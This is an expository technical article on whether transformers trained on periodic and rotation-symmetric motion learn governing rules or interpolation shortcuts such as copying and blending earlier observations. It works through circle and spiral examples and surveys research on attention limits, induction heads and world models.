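# Interpolation shortcuts in learned models of periodic and symmetric data

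## Two ways to predict a sequence

An interpolation shortcut predicts the next item in a sequence from where earlier items lie, without using the rule that produces the sequence. Neural networks that forecast moving objects can come to rely on such shortcuts, most easily when the data repeat or look the same after a rotation. Suppose a Ferris wheel turns once every ten minutes and someone notes the position of one cabin every minute. They can forecast the next position by looking up where the cabin was one turn (ten minutes) earlier, or by working out the wheel's speed from the last two notes, 36 degrees a minute, and adding that to the present position. The two forecasts are identical while the wheel turns steadily. If the operator then halves the speed, both forecasts are 18 degrees too far ahead one minute later, because no note yet reflects the slower motion. A minute after that, the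 forecast from speed is right again, but the forecast from the previous turn is 36 degrees off, and its error keeps growing for several more minutes.

### Sequence models, states and rules

A sequence model is a program that takes a list of observations in order and outputs a prediction of the next one. The observations it receives are its context. In next-step training, an algorithm runs a neural network over many recorded sequences, compares each prediction with the observation that came next, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to shrink the difference. For positions, a common measure of the difference is the squared distance, summed over all steps:

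L = Σₜ ‖xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, x₀)‖²

Here xₜ is the observation at step t and f is the network. L depends only on the output of f, so training does not directly favor one way of computing that output over another.

A rollout is a longer forecast, made by adding the network's own prediction to the context, predicting again, and repeating. Small errors can build up. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained a network on exact planetary positions and had it continue orbits for 50 steps. The predicted orbits were accurate at first, but often ended with the planet falling into the sun or flying off to infinity.

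The state of a system is the set of quantities that determine what happens next, such as position and velocity. The governing rule F maps the present state to the next one, sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ). In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) distinguish the state from the observation, yₜ = g(sₜ), which may omit part of the state. A record of positions omits velocity, for example, but two successive positions are enough to estimate it. Floris Takens proved a more general result, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) explain in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. If n numbers make up the state of a smooth system, then under mild conditions a window of 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity contains the whole state in distorted form. A network that applies the governing rule may therefore also need context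 to determine the present state.

### Attention and induction heads

Most of the experiments on this question use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer draws on its context through units called attention heads. For each position i in the context, a head computes a score sᵢ that measures how well the content there matches what the present position calls for. It then turns the scores into weights and outputs a weighted sum of vectors vᵢ, one computed from each position:

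wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),  output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add to one, so the head's output is a weighted average. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, show that, for vectors scaled to equal length, this is the same formula as kernel regression, which estimates an unknown value by averaging known ones and gives the nearest the most weight. If the head keeps only the k best matches, it becomes a nearest-neighbour method, and with k = 1 it outputs a single stored value.

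A single attention head averages its inputs, so it cannot subtract one from another. Duthé and colleagues trained one head, with no other layers, on the displacement of a vibrating mass, whose next value is exactly a₁xₜ + a₂xₜ₋₁. With a stiff spring, both coefficients were negative, and the head reproduced the motion by multiplying its average by a negative number. A softer spring required one positive and one negative coefficient, which a single multiplier cannot produce. The forecast still looked like an oscillation, but its frequency spectrum had no clear peak at the true 3.56 Hz. Two heads solved the problem, so the limit does not apply to transformers in general.

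An induction head is an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (the unit of text a language model reads, often a word or part of one) and copies the token that followed it. Given A B … A, it raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before, so the position of B also holds information about A. At the second A, the later head uses that information to find B and copy it. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), a single layer is not enough because B and the second A share no information at the start. Olsson and colleagues also propose a fuzzy version that accepts a near match to A. This version is the relevant one for measurements such as positions,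 which seldom repeat exactly.

How much induction heads explain depends on the task. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models and mostly correlational evidence for large ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, switched off heads in 12 language models. In models above a billion parameters, switching off induction heads hurt the learning of a task from ten examples no more than switching off random heads did, as long as the function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task, stayed on. Induction heads mattered more for the general fall in error between the 50th and the 500th token. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split and finds that removing induction heads has a larger effect later in the context. In *A circuit for predicting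 hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial token sequences without their induction heads.

### Copying, blending and curve fitting

Copying means finding the earlier stretch of context most like the current one and repeating what followed it. Induction heads do this with tokens, and some time-series models do it with measurements of chaotic systems. For the cabin, it means finding the note closest to the current position and predicting the note that came after it.

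Blending predicts a weighted average of several earlier observations, such as the positions noted one, two and three turns ago. Softmax attention computes exactly this when the vectors it averages are the observations themselves.

Curve fitting estimates the shape of the whole path from the context and continues along it. Kepler did this with the elliptical orbits of the planets, before Newton explained them by gravity.

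A network that uses the governing rule estimates the current state and applies F to it. Once it has the state, it doesn't need the rest of the path.

Noise can make a shortcut more accurate than the rule. Suppose each measurement of the cabin's angle has an independent error with variance σ². The forecast from the last two measurements is 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁, and its error has variance 4σ² + σ² = 5σ². Averaging measurements from the same point in m earlier turns reduces the error variance to σ²/m, so next-step training favours the average on noisy, repeating data. Estimating the speed from many measurements would make the rule more accurate, but the method would then be close to curve fitting. Applying the rule and fitting a curve differ little on a path as simple as a circle at constant speed.

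In work on time series, "interpolation" usually means filling gaps. In *Latent Mixture of Symmetries for Sample-Efficient Dynamic Learning* (2025), for example, a model interpolates when it restores points deleted from a series and extrapolates when it predicts the second half from the first. By that standard, every next-step forecast is extrapolation, because it lies after the last observation. The term "interpolation shortcut" refers instead to interpolation in space, where the cabin's next position lies among positions already in the context.

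A network can also interpolate between its training examples. *Integrating prior knowledge in equation discovery* (2026) uses "dynamics interpolation" for forecasts from states that are absent from the training data but within its range, and warns that a model might memorise a training trajectory without learning the equations. This kind of interpolation is compatible with using the governing rule, because a network may well approximate F by interpolating between training states. Deleting the older part of the context does not affect what the network learned this way, which is stored in its parameters, but it does remove the earlier observations that a forecast based on copying or blending relies on.

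### Repetition and symmetry

Three properties of data often occur together, and each helps a network in its own way.

- **A path that repeats in time.** After some period P the observations come round again, xₜ₊ₚ = xₜ. Once the context covers a full period, it contains the answer.
- **A governing rule that is the same in every direction.** Rotating the state and then applying the rule gives the same result as applying the rule and then rotating, F(Rs) = R F(s) for every rotation R. Mathematicians call this equivariance. What a network learns about motion in one direction then holds in all others.
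- **A data set that looks the same after a rotation.** Every trajectory is as likely as its rotated copy. The network meets each shape in many orientations and can learn them case by case, even if it never represents the rule they share.

A toy train on an oval track repeats its path, but the track is not the same in every direction. The spiral system in *Latent Mixture of Symmetries* follows a rule with rotation symmetry, but a point spiralling inwards never returns to an earlier position. If planets' elliptical orbits all point the same way, the data set is asymmetric even though the law of motion is symmetric. The simulated orbits of Liu and colleagues combine periodicity, a symmetric law and a symmetric data set: the paths are closed ellipses, the force points towards the sun and depends only on distance from it, and the orientation of each orbit is uniformly random. Any of these properties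 could contribute to accurate forecasts on such data.

A network can also behave symmetrically without a symmetric design. *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators* (2026) examined networks that forecast fields whose governing equations are the same everywhere. Shifting the input shifted the output to match, with a typical error of about one percent or less, even though no hard constraint enforced this.

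### Why a low error cannot decide

Let f be a network that applies the governing rule and g one that copies. If f and g give the same output for every context in a test set, they have the same one-step error, however large the test set is. Recording more turns of a steady wheel, for example, would not distinguish them. A rollout may not distinguish them either. Their first predictions agree, so their next contexts agree, and this continues as long as the forecast stays among contexts where f and g give the same output. Real networks agree only approximately, which makes them even harder to tell apart because noise can hide a small difference.

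In an extreme case described by Li and colleagues, a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, without a model of the game in any useful sense. To tell f from g, an experimenter needs either contexts where the two give different predictions, such as a wheel that changes speed, or evidence from inside the network.

The most common tool for studying a network's internals is the linear probe, which tests whether a linear function of the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, can predict a given quantity. The researcher records activations h for many inputs where the quantity y is known, fits ŷ = Wh + b on some of them, and checks the fit on the rest. For a continuous quantity such as a force, the usual score is R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than always guessing the mean.

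A high probe score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They recommend repeating the fit with random labels, to see how much of the score could come from the probe's flexibility, and then changing the activations to see whether the output changes accordingly. Li and colleagues add a comparison with the raw input. Velocity is a linear function of the last two positions, so a probe that recovers it from a network with both positions in its context may have found nothing that the network had to learn. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when several descriptions of the state can be read from the network, a standard probe cannot show which one the network uses.

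### Two senses of "world model"

Researchers often frame this question as whether a network has learned a "world model", but they disagree on what counts as one. In the weak sense, a world model is a system that predicts well. In the strong sense, it must produce its predictions from the states and rules that generate the data.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a similar divide between prediction and understanding. People who want prediction look for accurate, stable and controllable forecasts, even if nobody can interpret the model's internals, while people who want understanding look for an internal state that helps them explain events and work out the effects of an intervention. The team puts understanding first, but notes that a model with the right compact state may still produce poor images, and that a video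 generator may produce realistic ones without representing causes correctly.

The weak sense can still be demanding. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) requires coherence over long forecasts, the right response to interventions and respect for constraints, and a weather emulator can qualify. A program that copies the cabin's last turn would meet the coherence requirement on a steady wheel but fail as soon as the operator touched the controls. That failure doesn't matter to someone who only ever needs forecasts of the steady wheel, which is the best argument for the weak sense.

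Defenders of the strong sense require more than good output. Liu and colleagues call prediction "necessary but not sufficient". Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, argue that a useful world model must capture the properties and interactions that determine and explain how a system changes. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that different tests for a world model can lead to different conclusions. The definitions behind the tests also differ. Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a set of states and a mapping from inputs to those states, and they judge a network by how it generalises from small new data sets. Li and colleagues look for a simple function that recovers a simplified state of the world from the network's activations, and they leave aside how actions change that state. A network that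 encoded the shape of an orbit and computed its forecasts from that shape could meet their definition without representing any force.

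## A point moving round a circle: why earlier observations can be enough

A cabin on a steady Ferris wheel turns through the same angle θ between one observation and the next. Let xₜ be its position at step t, relative to the centre of the wheel. The governing rule is then

xₜ₊₁ = R xₜ

where R is the rotation by θ. This system is simple enough to compare the different kinds of forecast on paper.

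### The rule needs only the last two points

Turn an arrow forwards by θ, turn the same arrow backwards by θ, and add the results. The sideways parts cancel, which leaves the original arrow multiplied by 2 cos θ. For the arrow xₜ this means that xₜ₊₁ + xₜ₋₁ = 2 cos θ xₜ, and so

xₜ₊₁ = 2 cos θ xₜ − xₜ₋₁

The formula does not depend on the radius, the starting angle or the direction of travel. Clockwise and anticlockwise wheels have the same cos θ, and the order of the last two points shows which way the cabin is going. A forecaster who doesn't know the speed can calculate cos θ from two successive positions, because their dot product is r² cos θ, where r is the radius. At θ = 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, the formula is xₜ₊₁ = 1.755xₜ − xₜ₋₁.

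Attention can do this calculation exactly, at least without the softmax. In *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024) studied sequences of the form xₜ₊₁ = W xₜ. Each sequence has a different W that preserves lengths, as rotations do, so the network must infer W from context. Their layer multiplies each raw score by a learned number for the position, so the weight can be negative. For rotations, they prove that one solution with zero error has a learned number of 2 for the latest point and −1 for the point before it. The raw score is a dot product, and it supplies the factor of cos θ.

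### Copying from an earlier turn

Copying does not require cos θ. It finds an earlier point xₛ close to xₜ and predicts xₛ₊₁. The error of this forecast is

‖xₜ₊₁ − xₛ₊₁‖ = ‖R(xₜ − xₛ)‖ = ‖xₜ − xₛ‖

because a rotation preserves distances. The forecast is therefore exactly as far off as the match was, and the mismatch stays the same however long a stretch one copies. In a chaotic system it would grow from step to step.

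Two observations k steps apart lie a distance 2r |sin(kθ/2)| from each other. The figures in the following example come from direct calculation with this formula, not from an experiment. Take r = 1 and θ = 0.5. One turn then lasts 12.57 steps, so the cabin never returns to exactly the same position, but some earlier observations come close to the next one:

| Steps before the target | Angle turned since (radians) | Nearest whole number of turns (radians) | Offset from the target (radians) |
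|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.0 | 6.283 | 0.283 ahead |
| 13 | 6.5 | 6.283 | 0.217 behind |
| 25 | 12.5 | 12.566 | 0.066 ahead |
| 88 | 44.0 | 43.982 | 0.018 behind |

For such small offsets, the straight-line distance almost equals the angle, so with 25 observations in the context, a copy misses by 0.066, or less than 7% of the radius. No observation between 26 and 87 steps back is closer.

In a short context, no observation is as close to the next position. In Liu's *Physics 2* (2026), transformers continue circles with this same step of 0.5 radians from ten given points. Those points span only 4.5 radians, so the observation closest to the next position is the latest one, 0.49 radii away.

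In a rollout, small errors add up. A program that always copies from 25 steps back repeats the same 25 positions, and with each pass its prediction moves another 0.066 radians ahead of the real cabin. The prediction is 0.27 radians ahead after 100 steps and 2.7 radians ahead after 1,000, which is most of the way to the opposite side of the wheel.

Copying also needs enough information to find the right match. If the record held only the cabin's height, a single height could match two positions, one on the way up and one on the way down, and it would take two successive heights to tell them apart.

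### Blending two earlier observations

The observation 25 steps before the target is 0.066 radians too far ahead, and the one 13 steps before is 0.217 radians too far behind, so a weighted average can cancel most of the error. The first is closer to the target and should get the larger weight, 0.217/(0.066 + 0.217) ≈ 0.77, which leaves 0.23 for the second. The remaining offset along the circle is 0.77 × 0.066 − 0.23 × 0.217, or about 0.001 radians.

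But the average lies on the straight line between the two observations, so it is slightly inside the circle. For offsets a and b on either side of the target, its distance from the circle is about ab/2 at radius 1, or 0.007 in the example. The total error is also about 0.007, a ninth of the error of the better copy.

A rollout with this blend stays close to the correct angle but spirals inwards, and its radius shrinks by about a quarter over 1,000 steps. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) describes a related collapse towards the mean in rollouts of attention without softmax, on series where each value depends linearly on the previous ones.

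A small multiplier removes the gap. If the network stretches the average by 0.7% and adjusts the weights slightly, the forecast becomes exact:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.770 xₜ₋₂₄ + 0.237 xₜ₋₁₂

This has the same form as the governing rule in the previous subsections, with two older observations in place of the last two. In general, observations j and k steps before the target determine it through

xₜ₊₁ = [sin(kθ) xₜ₊₁₋ⱼ − sin(jθ) xₜ₊₁₋ₖ] / sin((k − j)θ)

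unless they lie on one line through the centre. With j = 1 and k = 2 the formula reduces to 2 cos θ xₜ − xₜ₋₁. With j = 13 and k = 25 it gives the blend, and both coefficients are positive because the two observations lie on either side of the target. So a network that blends old observations can be exactly right on every steady wheel with this θ.

### Using a step from another part of the circle

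Copying works only if the context contains a point near the present one, so the context usually has to cover about a full turn. Rotation symmetry removes this requirement. Suppose the context includes a step the cabin took at the bottom of the wheel, and the cabin is now at the top. Rotating that step by 180 degrees gives the next step.

Complex numbers make the calculation short. Write the position as z = x + iy, so that a turn by θ multiplies z by e^(iθ). The ratio zₛ₊₁/zₛ equals e^(iθ) wherever on the circle the step took place, and

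zₜ₊₁ = zₜ × zₛ₊₁/zₛ

With s = t − 1, two observations are enough. Sander and colleagues also derive this solution, for sequences in which each coordinate is a complex number of length 1 that turns at its own speed. Their layer multiplies the latest point by the conjugate (the mirror image) of the previous point, which gives e^(iθ), and then multiplies the latest point by the result.

If the step is the latest one, this method is equivalent to applying the governing rule with θ estimated from the present motion. If the step is much older, the method has the same weakness as copying, because it relies on the cabin's speed at that earlier time. The calculation is harder for a transformer than a lookup is, because a softmax head multiplies observations by matrices that stay fixed after training and cannot directly multiply by an angle it has just measured. Copying avoids this difficulty even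 when each sequence has a different speed.

### On a straight line, the next point is out of reach

As θ shrinks and the radius grows, the circle straightens out and 2 cos θ approaches 2. The rule becomes

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁

Steady motion in a straight line is in one respect easier to predict than motion round a circle, because the coefficients are the same at every speed. But a point moving steadily to the right is always further right than before, and an average with positive weights can't exceed the largest number in it. The best such average is the latest position, which is one step short.

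The same limit holds in any number of dimensions. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) point out in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* that the output of a softmax head always lies in the convex hull of the vectors it averages. In the plane, the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them.

Strictly speaking, the next point on a circle also lies outside the hull, unless the path repeats exactly. The hull is a polygon with its corners on the circle, and the next point lies beyond one of its sides. But the gap can become small. In the example with θ = 0.5, it is 0.30 after ten observations and 0.007 after 25. On a straight line with steps of the same length, it stays at 0.49.

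Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe this weakness statistically in *Local Linear Attention*. A local average is biased near the edge of the data, where all the neighbours lie on one side, and they expect this to happen often in next-step prediction. Motion along a line always ends at such an edge, but a circle has no edge once the context covers a full turn. Their alternative to softmax attention fits a sloping line to the nearby values instead of averaging them, so it can continue past the last observation.

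Twitty, Pham and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Similarity* that a single head cannot match a rule such as 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ on all inputs, even by changing its weights with the input. They scale the whole input down towards zero. The scores shrink faster than the input, so the softmax weights approach those of a plain average, while the rule keeps its coefficients of 2 and −1 at every scale.

The proof also applies to repeating signals, but it rules out only one way of forecasting them. If the context covers a whole number of periods, a least-squares fit of a sine and a cosine gives each observation a weight, and these weights sum to zero. Softmax weights sum to one, so a single head can't perform this fit. It can still copy the observation from exactly one period earlier, which gives the same forecast when there is no noise.

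When the measurements are noisy, the fit is more accurate than an average over earlier turns. If a single measurement has variance σ², averaging over m earlier turns leaves an error variance of σ²/m. The fit uses the whole curve, so with P steps per turn its error variance is 2σ²/(mP), which is six times smaller at 12 steps per turn.

### One attention head on a straight line

Liu (2026), in *Physics 1 -- Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion*, trained a model with one attention head and no other layers to predict x₂ = 2x₁ − x₀ from two positions on a line. The model reached a squared error of about 0.001.

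This would have been impossible with constant attention weights, because 2 and −1 have opposite signs. The same problem arose for Duthé and colleagues' single head with the softer spring. Liu found that the weights changed with the input. The weight on x₁ was close to 0.300 + 0.068x₁ − 0.006x₀, with an R² of 0.996.

The model can produce a negative coefficient because of how it marks positions. Before the head takes its average, the model adds a learned constant to each observation, p₀ to the first and p₁ to the second. When x₁ increases, the head shifts weight from p₀ to p₁, and the output changes roughly in proportion to x₁(p₁ − p₀). Training can give this term whatever size and sign is needed, and in Liu's model the two constants moved apart early in training. For small inputs, the output was proportional to 1.94x₁ − x₀. The output also contained squares and products of the inputs, so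 the approximation is good only over a limited range.

Liu arrived at this model by removing parts from a larger one until it stopped learning. The smallest versions learned only from some random starting values, and one version failed from all ten starting values until Liu scaled the inputs down to a tenth of their size. Selecting the successful runs is reasonable for studying what a working solution looks like, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would find one.

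Liu suspects that deeper transformers would also only approximate the rule, and concludes that "AI physicists" will need a different kind of model. The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because adding the parts the small model lacks is enough to make the calculation exact.

### What the rest of a transformer adds

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that each head in a full transformer multiplies its input by value and output matrices. The heads work independently and add their results to the residual stream, a running sum that also carries the original input. Each of these features loosens the restriction to averages with positive weights.

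Value and output matrices can rotate, stretch or reverse a vector. For a wheel with a fixed θ, a head that attends only to the present point and multiplies it by R predicts the next position exactly. A head that reverses the sign can use the observation 44 steps before the target, which lies almost directly opposite it, with an error of only 0.009. Ammar (2026), on *Ammar's Blog*, trained a single attention layer to advance the position and momentum of an oscillator with a fixed frequency, and the relative error was still around 0.0001 after 200 steps. The layer received only one time step, so it had nothing to average, and Ammar later recognised that it amounted to linear regression.

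A second head makes subtraction possible. Suppose head A puts a weight of 0.9 on xₜ and 0.1 on xₜ₋₁, and head B does the reverse. Then

2.375A − 1.375B = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁

exactly, for inputs of any size. The residual stream can take the place of the second head if the network scales the present point and the head's output separately: three times xₜ, minus twice the plain average of xₜ and xₜ₋₁, is again 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁.

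Lu, Han and colleagues say in *ZeroS* (2026) that positive weights force models to use several layers even for simple differencing. The two-head example shows that this limit applies to single heads, not whole layers. Richter and Wattenhofer note that multiple heads and layers can represent functions that one average cannot, and *Settling* (2026) warns against extending the convex-hull argument to complete transformers. Extra layers matter most when θ varies between sequences, because the network then has to measure cos θ from the context and multiply xₜ by the result.

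Training may still fail to find a solution that the network could represent. In one of Twitty and colleagues' tests, transformers with two layers and two heads had to recover a mixture of three oscillations from heavy noise. The squared error was 0.097 with softmax attention and 0.003 with a version that allows negative weights. Sander and colleagues report that adding a softmax kept their layer from learning to infer rotations from the context. The difference can be much smaller on real data. When Twitty and colleagues changed the attention in an existing forecasting model, its error on electricity use fell from 0.177 to 0.170.

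### A circle that shrinks

Now suppose that friction reduces the radius by 1% at every step, so that xₜ₊₁ = 0.99R xₜ. At θ = 0.5 the local rule becomes

xₜ₊₁ = 1.738xₜ − 0.980xₜ₋₁

and is still exact. Copying does much worse. The observation 25 steps before the target dates from a time when the radius was 1/0.99²⁵ ≈ 1.29 times as large, so the forecast is about 29% too far from the centre. The best copy now comes from 13 steps before the target, and it misses by 27% of the current radius. The earlier blend, with weights of 0.77 and 0.23, comes out 24% too large.

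The next point of an inward spiral lies inside the earlier turns, so positive weights can still reach it, but the path no longer repeats. A network trained only on wheels that shrink at this rate could correct the copy from 25 steps back by multiplying it by 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78. If the rate differed from one sequence to the next, the network would have to measure it from the context.

Rotating an earlier step still works if the step is also scaled to the current radius. The ratio zₛ₊₁/zₛ is 0.99e^(iθ) everywhere on the spiral, so zₜ₊₁ = zₜ²/zₜ₋₁ holds exactly for any angle and rate of shrinking. Sander and colleagues' attention layer would need a correction because it multiplies by the conjugate of zₜ₋₁ instead of dividing by zₜ₋₁, which gives the same result only at radius 1.

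## Transformers trained on rotations and circular motion

The theory of how transformers learn rotations starts from the sequences that Sander and colleagues studied. Each sequence follows xₜ₊₁ = W xₜ with its own length-preserving matrix W, which the network has to infer from the context.

### Estimating W and applying it

Sander and colleagues define "in-context autoregressive learning" as computing a matrix from the context and then multiplying one of the observations by it. For the forecast to be right, the matrix must equal the power of W that maps the chosen observation to xₜ₊₁, which is W for the latest observation, xₜ, and W² for xₜ₋₁.

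Read literally, the definition also covers some copying. If a wheel turns exactly once in P steps, W to the power P is the identity matrix, so a network that copies the observation from P steps before the target has applied the correct power of W without estimating anything. But the definition fixes in advance which observation the network uses, and the period differs between sequences, so copying would work for only a few speeds.

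The proofs assume that the matrices commute, meaning that W₁ and W₂ give the same result in either order. Rotations of the plane about one centre always commute, so the assumption rules nothing out for a single wheel. It is restrictive in three dimensions, where a quarter turn about a vertical axis and a quarter turn about a horizontal one give a different result when their order is swapped. Matrices that commute share a coordinate system in which the problem splits into separate wheels, each with its own speed, and two successive observations are enough to determine all the speeds. Without the assumption, determining a system with five coordinates generally takes six observations.

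### One step of gradient descent

One way to estimate W is least squares, which looks for the matrix that minimises the sum of ½‖xₛ₊₁ − W xₛ‖² over all past steps. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that next-step training builds a procedure of this kind into the network, so that the network improves an estimate by gradient descent while it processes the context. Gradient descent moves an estimate in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Starting from W = 0, one step of size η gives

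Ŵ = η Σₛ xₛ₊₁ xₛᵀ

and the forecast is

Ŵxₜ = η Σₛ (xₛ · xₜ) xₛ₊₁

An attention layer without softmax can compute this sum if each position in its input holds both the current observation and the previous one. A two-head softmax layer can produce these pairs to any precision. Sander and colleagues prove that, with this paired input, the gradient step is the best solution for a single layer if each block of the layer's matrices is a multiple of the identity.

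The forecast formula also describes a kind of blending. It weights the observation that followed each earlier one by how well the earlier one matches the current one. Unlike the weights of a softmax head, these weights can be negative and need not add to one, but the forecast is still a combination of old observations. Because a gradient step and an interpolation shortcut can be the same calculation in a linear system, evidence that a network performs a gradient step doesn't rule out an interpolation shortcut.

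On a circle, this forecast works best when the context covers whole turns. The earlier points are then spread evenly around the circle, and a step size of η = 2/(nr²) recovers W exactly, where n is the number of past steps and r is the radius. With only ten observations at 0.5 radians per step, the forecast using the same formula for η misses the next point by 23% of the radius.

Sander and colleagues avoid this distortion by writing each wheel's position as one complex number, but the step size η remains a problem. Their layer sums the terms without dividing by their number, so the forecast grows with context length. The best fixed η is about 3/(2T), where T is the length of the longest training sequence. Forecasts are then about the right size two thirds of the way through such a sequence and 1.5 times the correct size at the end.

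*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides by the number of terms and lets the starting point vary. It proves that training reaches the gradient-step solution if the coordinates of the starting point are independent, identically distributed and zero on average, and if the layer's matrices start out diagonal. However, this solution forecasts badly. When the coordinates are normally distributed, the forecast shrinks on average to a fifth of the correct value, even with a very long context.

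This happens because the layer multiplies the correct forecast for each wheel by a constant times the square of that wheel's radius. A constant that suits small wheels makes the forecasts for large ones far too big. These errors dominate the squared error, so training settles on a small constant. The forecast is exact only in special cases, such as when a single wheel moves in each sequence and always has the same radius. Zheng and colleagues also prove that, for the fixed starting point in Sander and colleagues' theory, training without the restriction on the matrices doesn't generally end at plain gradient descent.

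Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, find a similar limit for systems that decay towards zero while random noise disturbs them. A single layer without softmax keeps some error however long the sequence is. A stack of layers can do nearly as well as least squares if its depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. In one dimension, with xₜ = wxₜ₋₁ plus noise of variance σ², the average of xₜ² approaches σ²/(1 − w²), which depends on the unknown w, so no fixed η suits every sequence. Least squares divides by that average, and the extra layers approximate the division step by step.

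### The exact solution for rotations

Rotations of a fixed radius let a single layer without softmax do better than a gradient step. For a rotation R(θ) by the angle θ,

2 cos θ R(θ) − I = R(2θ)

where I is the identity matrix. Applied to xₜ₋₁, the right-hand side gives W²xₜ₋₁, which is the next position. The left-hand side gives 2 cos θ xₜ − xₜ₋₁, the local rule from the previous section.

The layer gets these coefficients from its attention scores and the learned position numbers 2 and −1, but only because it compares observations with xₜ₋₁. Transformers normally compare them with xₜ, which would put the factor cos θ on xₜ₋₁, where it doesn't belong. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that using xₜ₋₁ departs from normal practice and say that zero error requires it.

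They also prove that every zero-error solution of this layer gives zero weight to all observations before the last two, so it cannot copy from an earlier turn. The proof relies on the variety of the training data, because the forecast has to be right for almost every angle and a formula that uses earlier observations can be exact only for particular angles. In ten dimensions, training from random starting values recovered the predicted parameters.

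This result applies to a simplified layer, which failed to learn when softmax was added, as noted in the previous section. Full transformers are less limited. Sander and colleagues trained networks of one to six layers on five-dimensional sequences whose matrices did not commute. Simplified networks initially matched gradient descent run for one step per layer, but beyond three layers gradient descent was orders of magnitude more accurate. Full transformers, with softmax and feed-forward layers, were more accurate than gradient descent, though accuracy alone does not show which calculation they used.

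### When every sequence has nearly the same speed

When the speeds are similar, a trained layer can still give weight to older observations, despite the proof that the exact solution gives them none. Sander and colleagues trained only the position numbers of their layer on wheels with narrow ranges of speeds, from at most 7.2 degrees per step in the widest range to at most 1.2 in the narrowest. They stopped training once the error fell below 0.001. The latest observation had a weight close to 1, but older observations also had smoothly varying weights. When all wheels turn at about the same speed, many combinations of old observations predict almost equally well, so training can reach a low error without finding the exact solution.

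With a single speed, several formulas are exactly right, including the combination of observations from 13 and 25 steps before the target in the previous section. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, studied which formula transformers learn in a discrete version of this problem. Each number in their sequences is a fixed combination of the previous three, reduced to its remainder after division by 127. If the rule is

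qₜ = qₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₂ + qₜ₋₃

then the sequence also satisfies qₜ = 2qₜ₋₁ − qₜ₋₄. This formula needs two earlier numbers instead of three, but it reaches one step further back, so it can't make the first prediction.

When an alternative formula became available one or three steps late, the networks learned it readily and struggled to learn the original rule. With a delay of five or seven steps, they learned the alternative first and the original rule later. With a delay of nine or thirteen steps, they learned the original rule directly. Multiplying the weight of the first prediction in the training loss by 40 also suppressed the alternative.

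These alternatives are exact and do not depend on how close two numbers are, so they are not interpolation. But the experiment shows that a network trained on one fixed rule may replace it with a formula that uses older observations. It also shows that the first few predictions matter, because only the original rule can make them.

### Liu's circles

Liu, in *Physics 2*, trained transformers on points moving around circles, always at 0.5 radians per step. Each sequence had 50 points, almost four turns, with a random starting angle and a radius between 0.15 and 0.35. Liu divided the range of each coordinate into small intervals and gave the network one token for x and one for y at every step, a scheme also used in work on planetary orbits. The network predicted both tokens of the next point together. After training, it was given 10 points and generated another 90.

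In sufficiently large networks, the first few generated points followed the correct path. Later ones stayed near the circle but jumped from one part of it to another. Liu hypothesizes that the network learned that the radius is conserved and inferred its value from the context, but failed to maintain the motion.

Separate evidence shows that transformers can represent a radius. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained on points moving around circles with radii between 1 and 4. The points moved in either direction, in steps of varying size, and completed at most one turn. The average output of the second attention layer changed smoothly with the radius. When the researchers steered the network with a mixture of the averages for the smallest and largest circles, its forecasts moved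 to a radius in between. This is causal evidence that the network uses the radius. However, the steering test measured only the forecast's distance from the centre, not its progress along the circle.

In Liu's experiment, predictions that stay near the circle are weak evidence that the network learned a conservation law. All the given points lie on the circle, so a network that looks up the wrong earlier point will jump to another part of the circle. Uncertainty about the position is a less likely explanation, because if the network spread its forecast over the whole circle and chose x and y separately, many of its points would land well off it.

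Copying can't explain the first correct points, because the ten given points cover less than a full turn and the path doesn't pass its starting point until the fourth generated point. The network must have learned something about the motion. With a single speed, it can simply store the turn of 0.5 radians in its parameters and apply it to the latest point, whose distance from the centre gives the radius. This would be the governing rule for that one speed, but the experiment can't show whether the network could estimate an unfamiliar speed from the context, as Sander and colleagues' sequences require.

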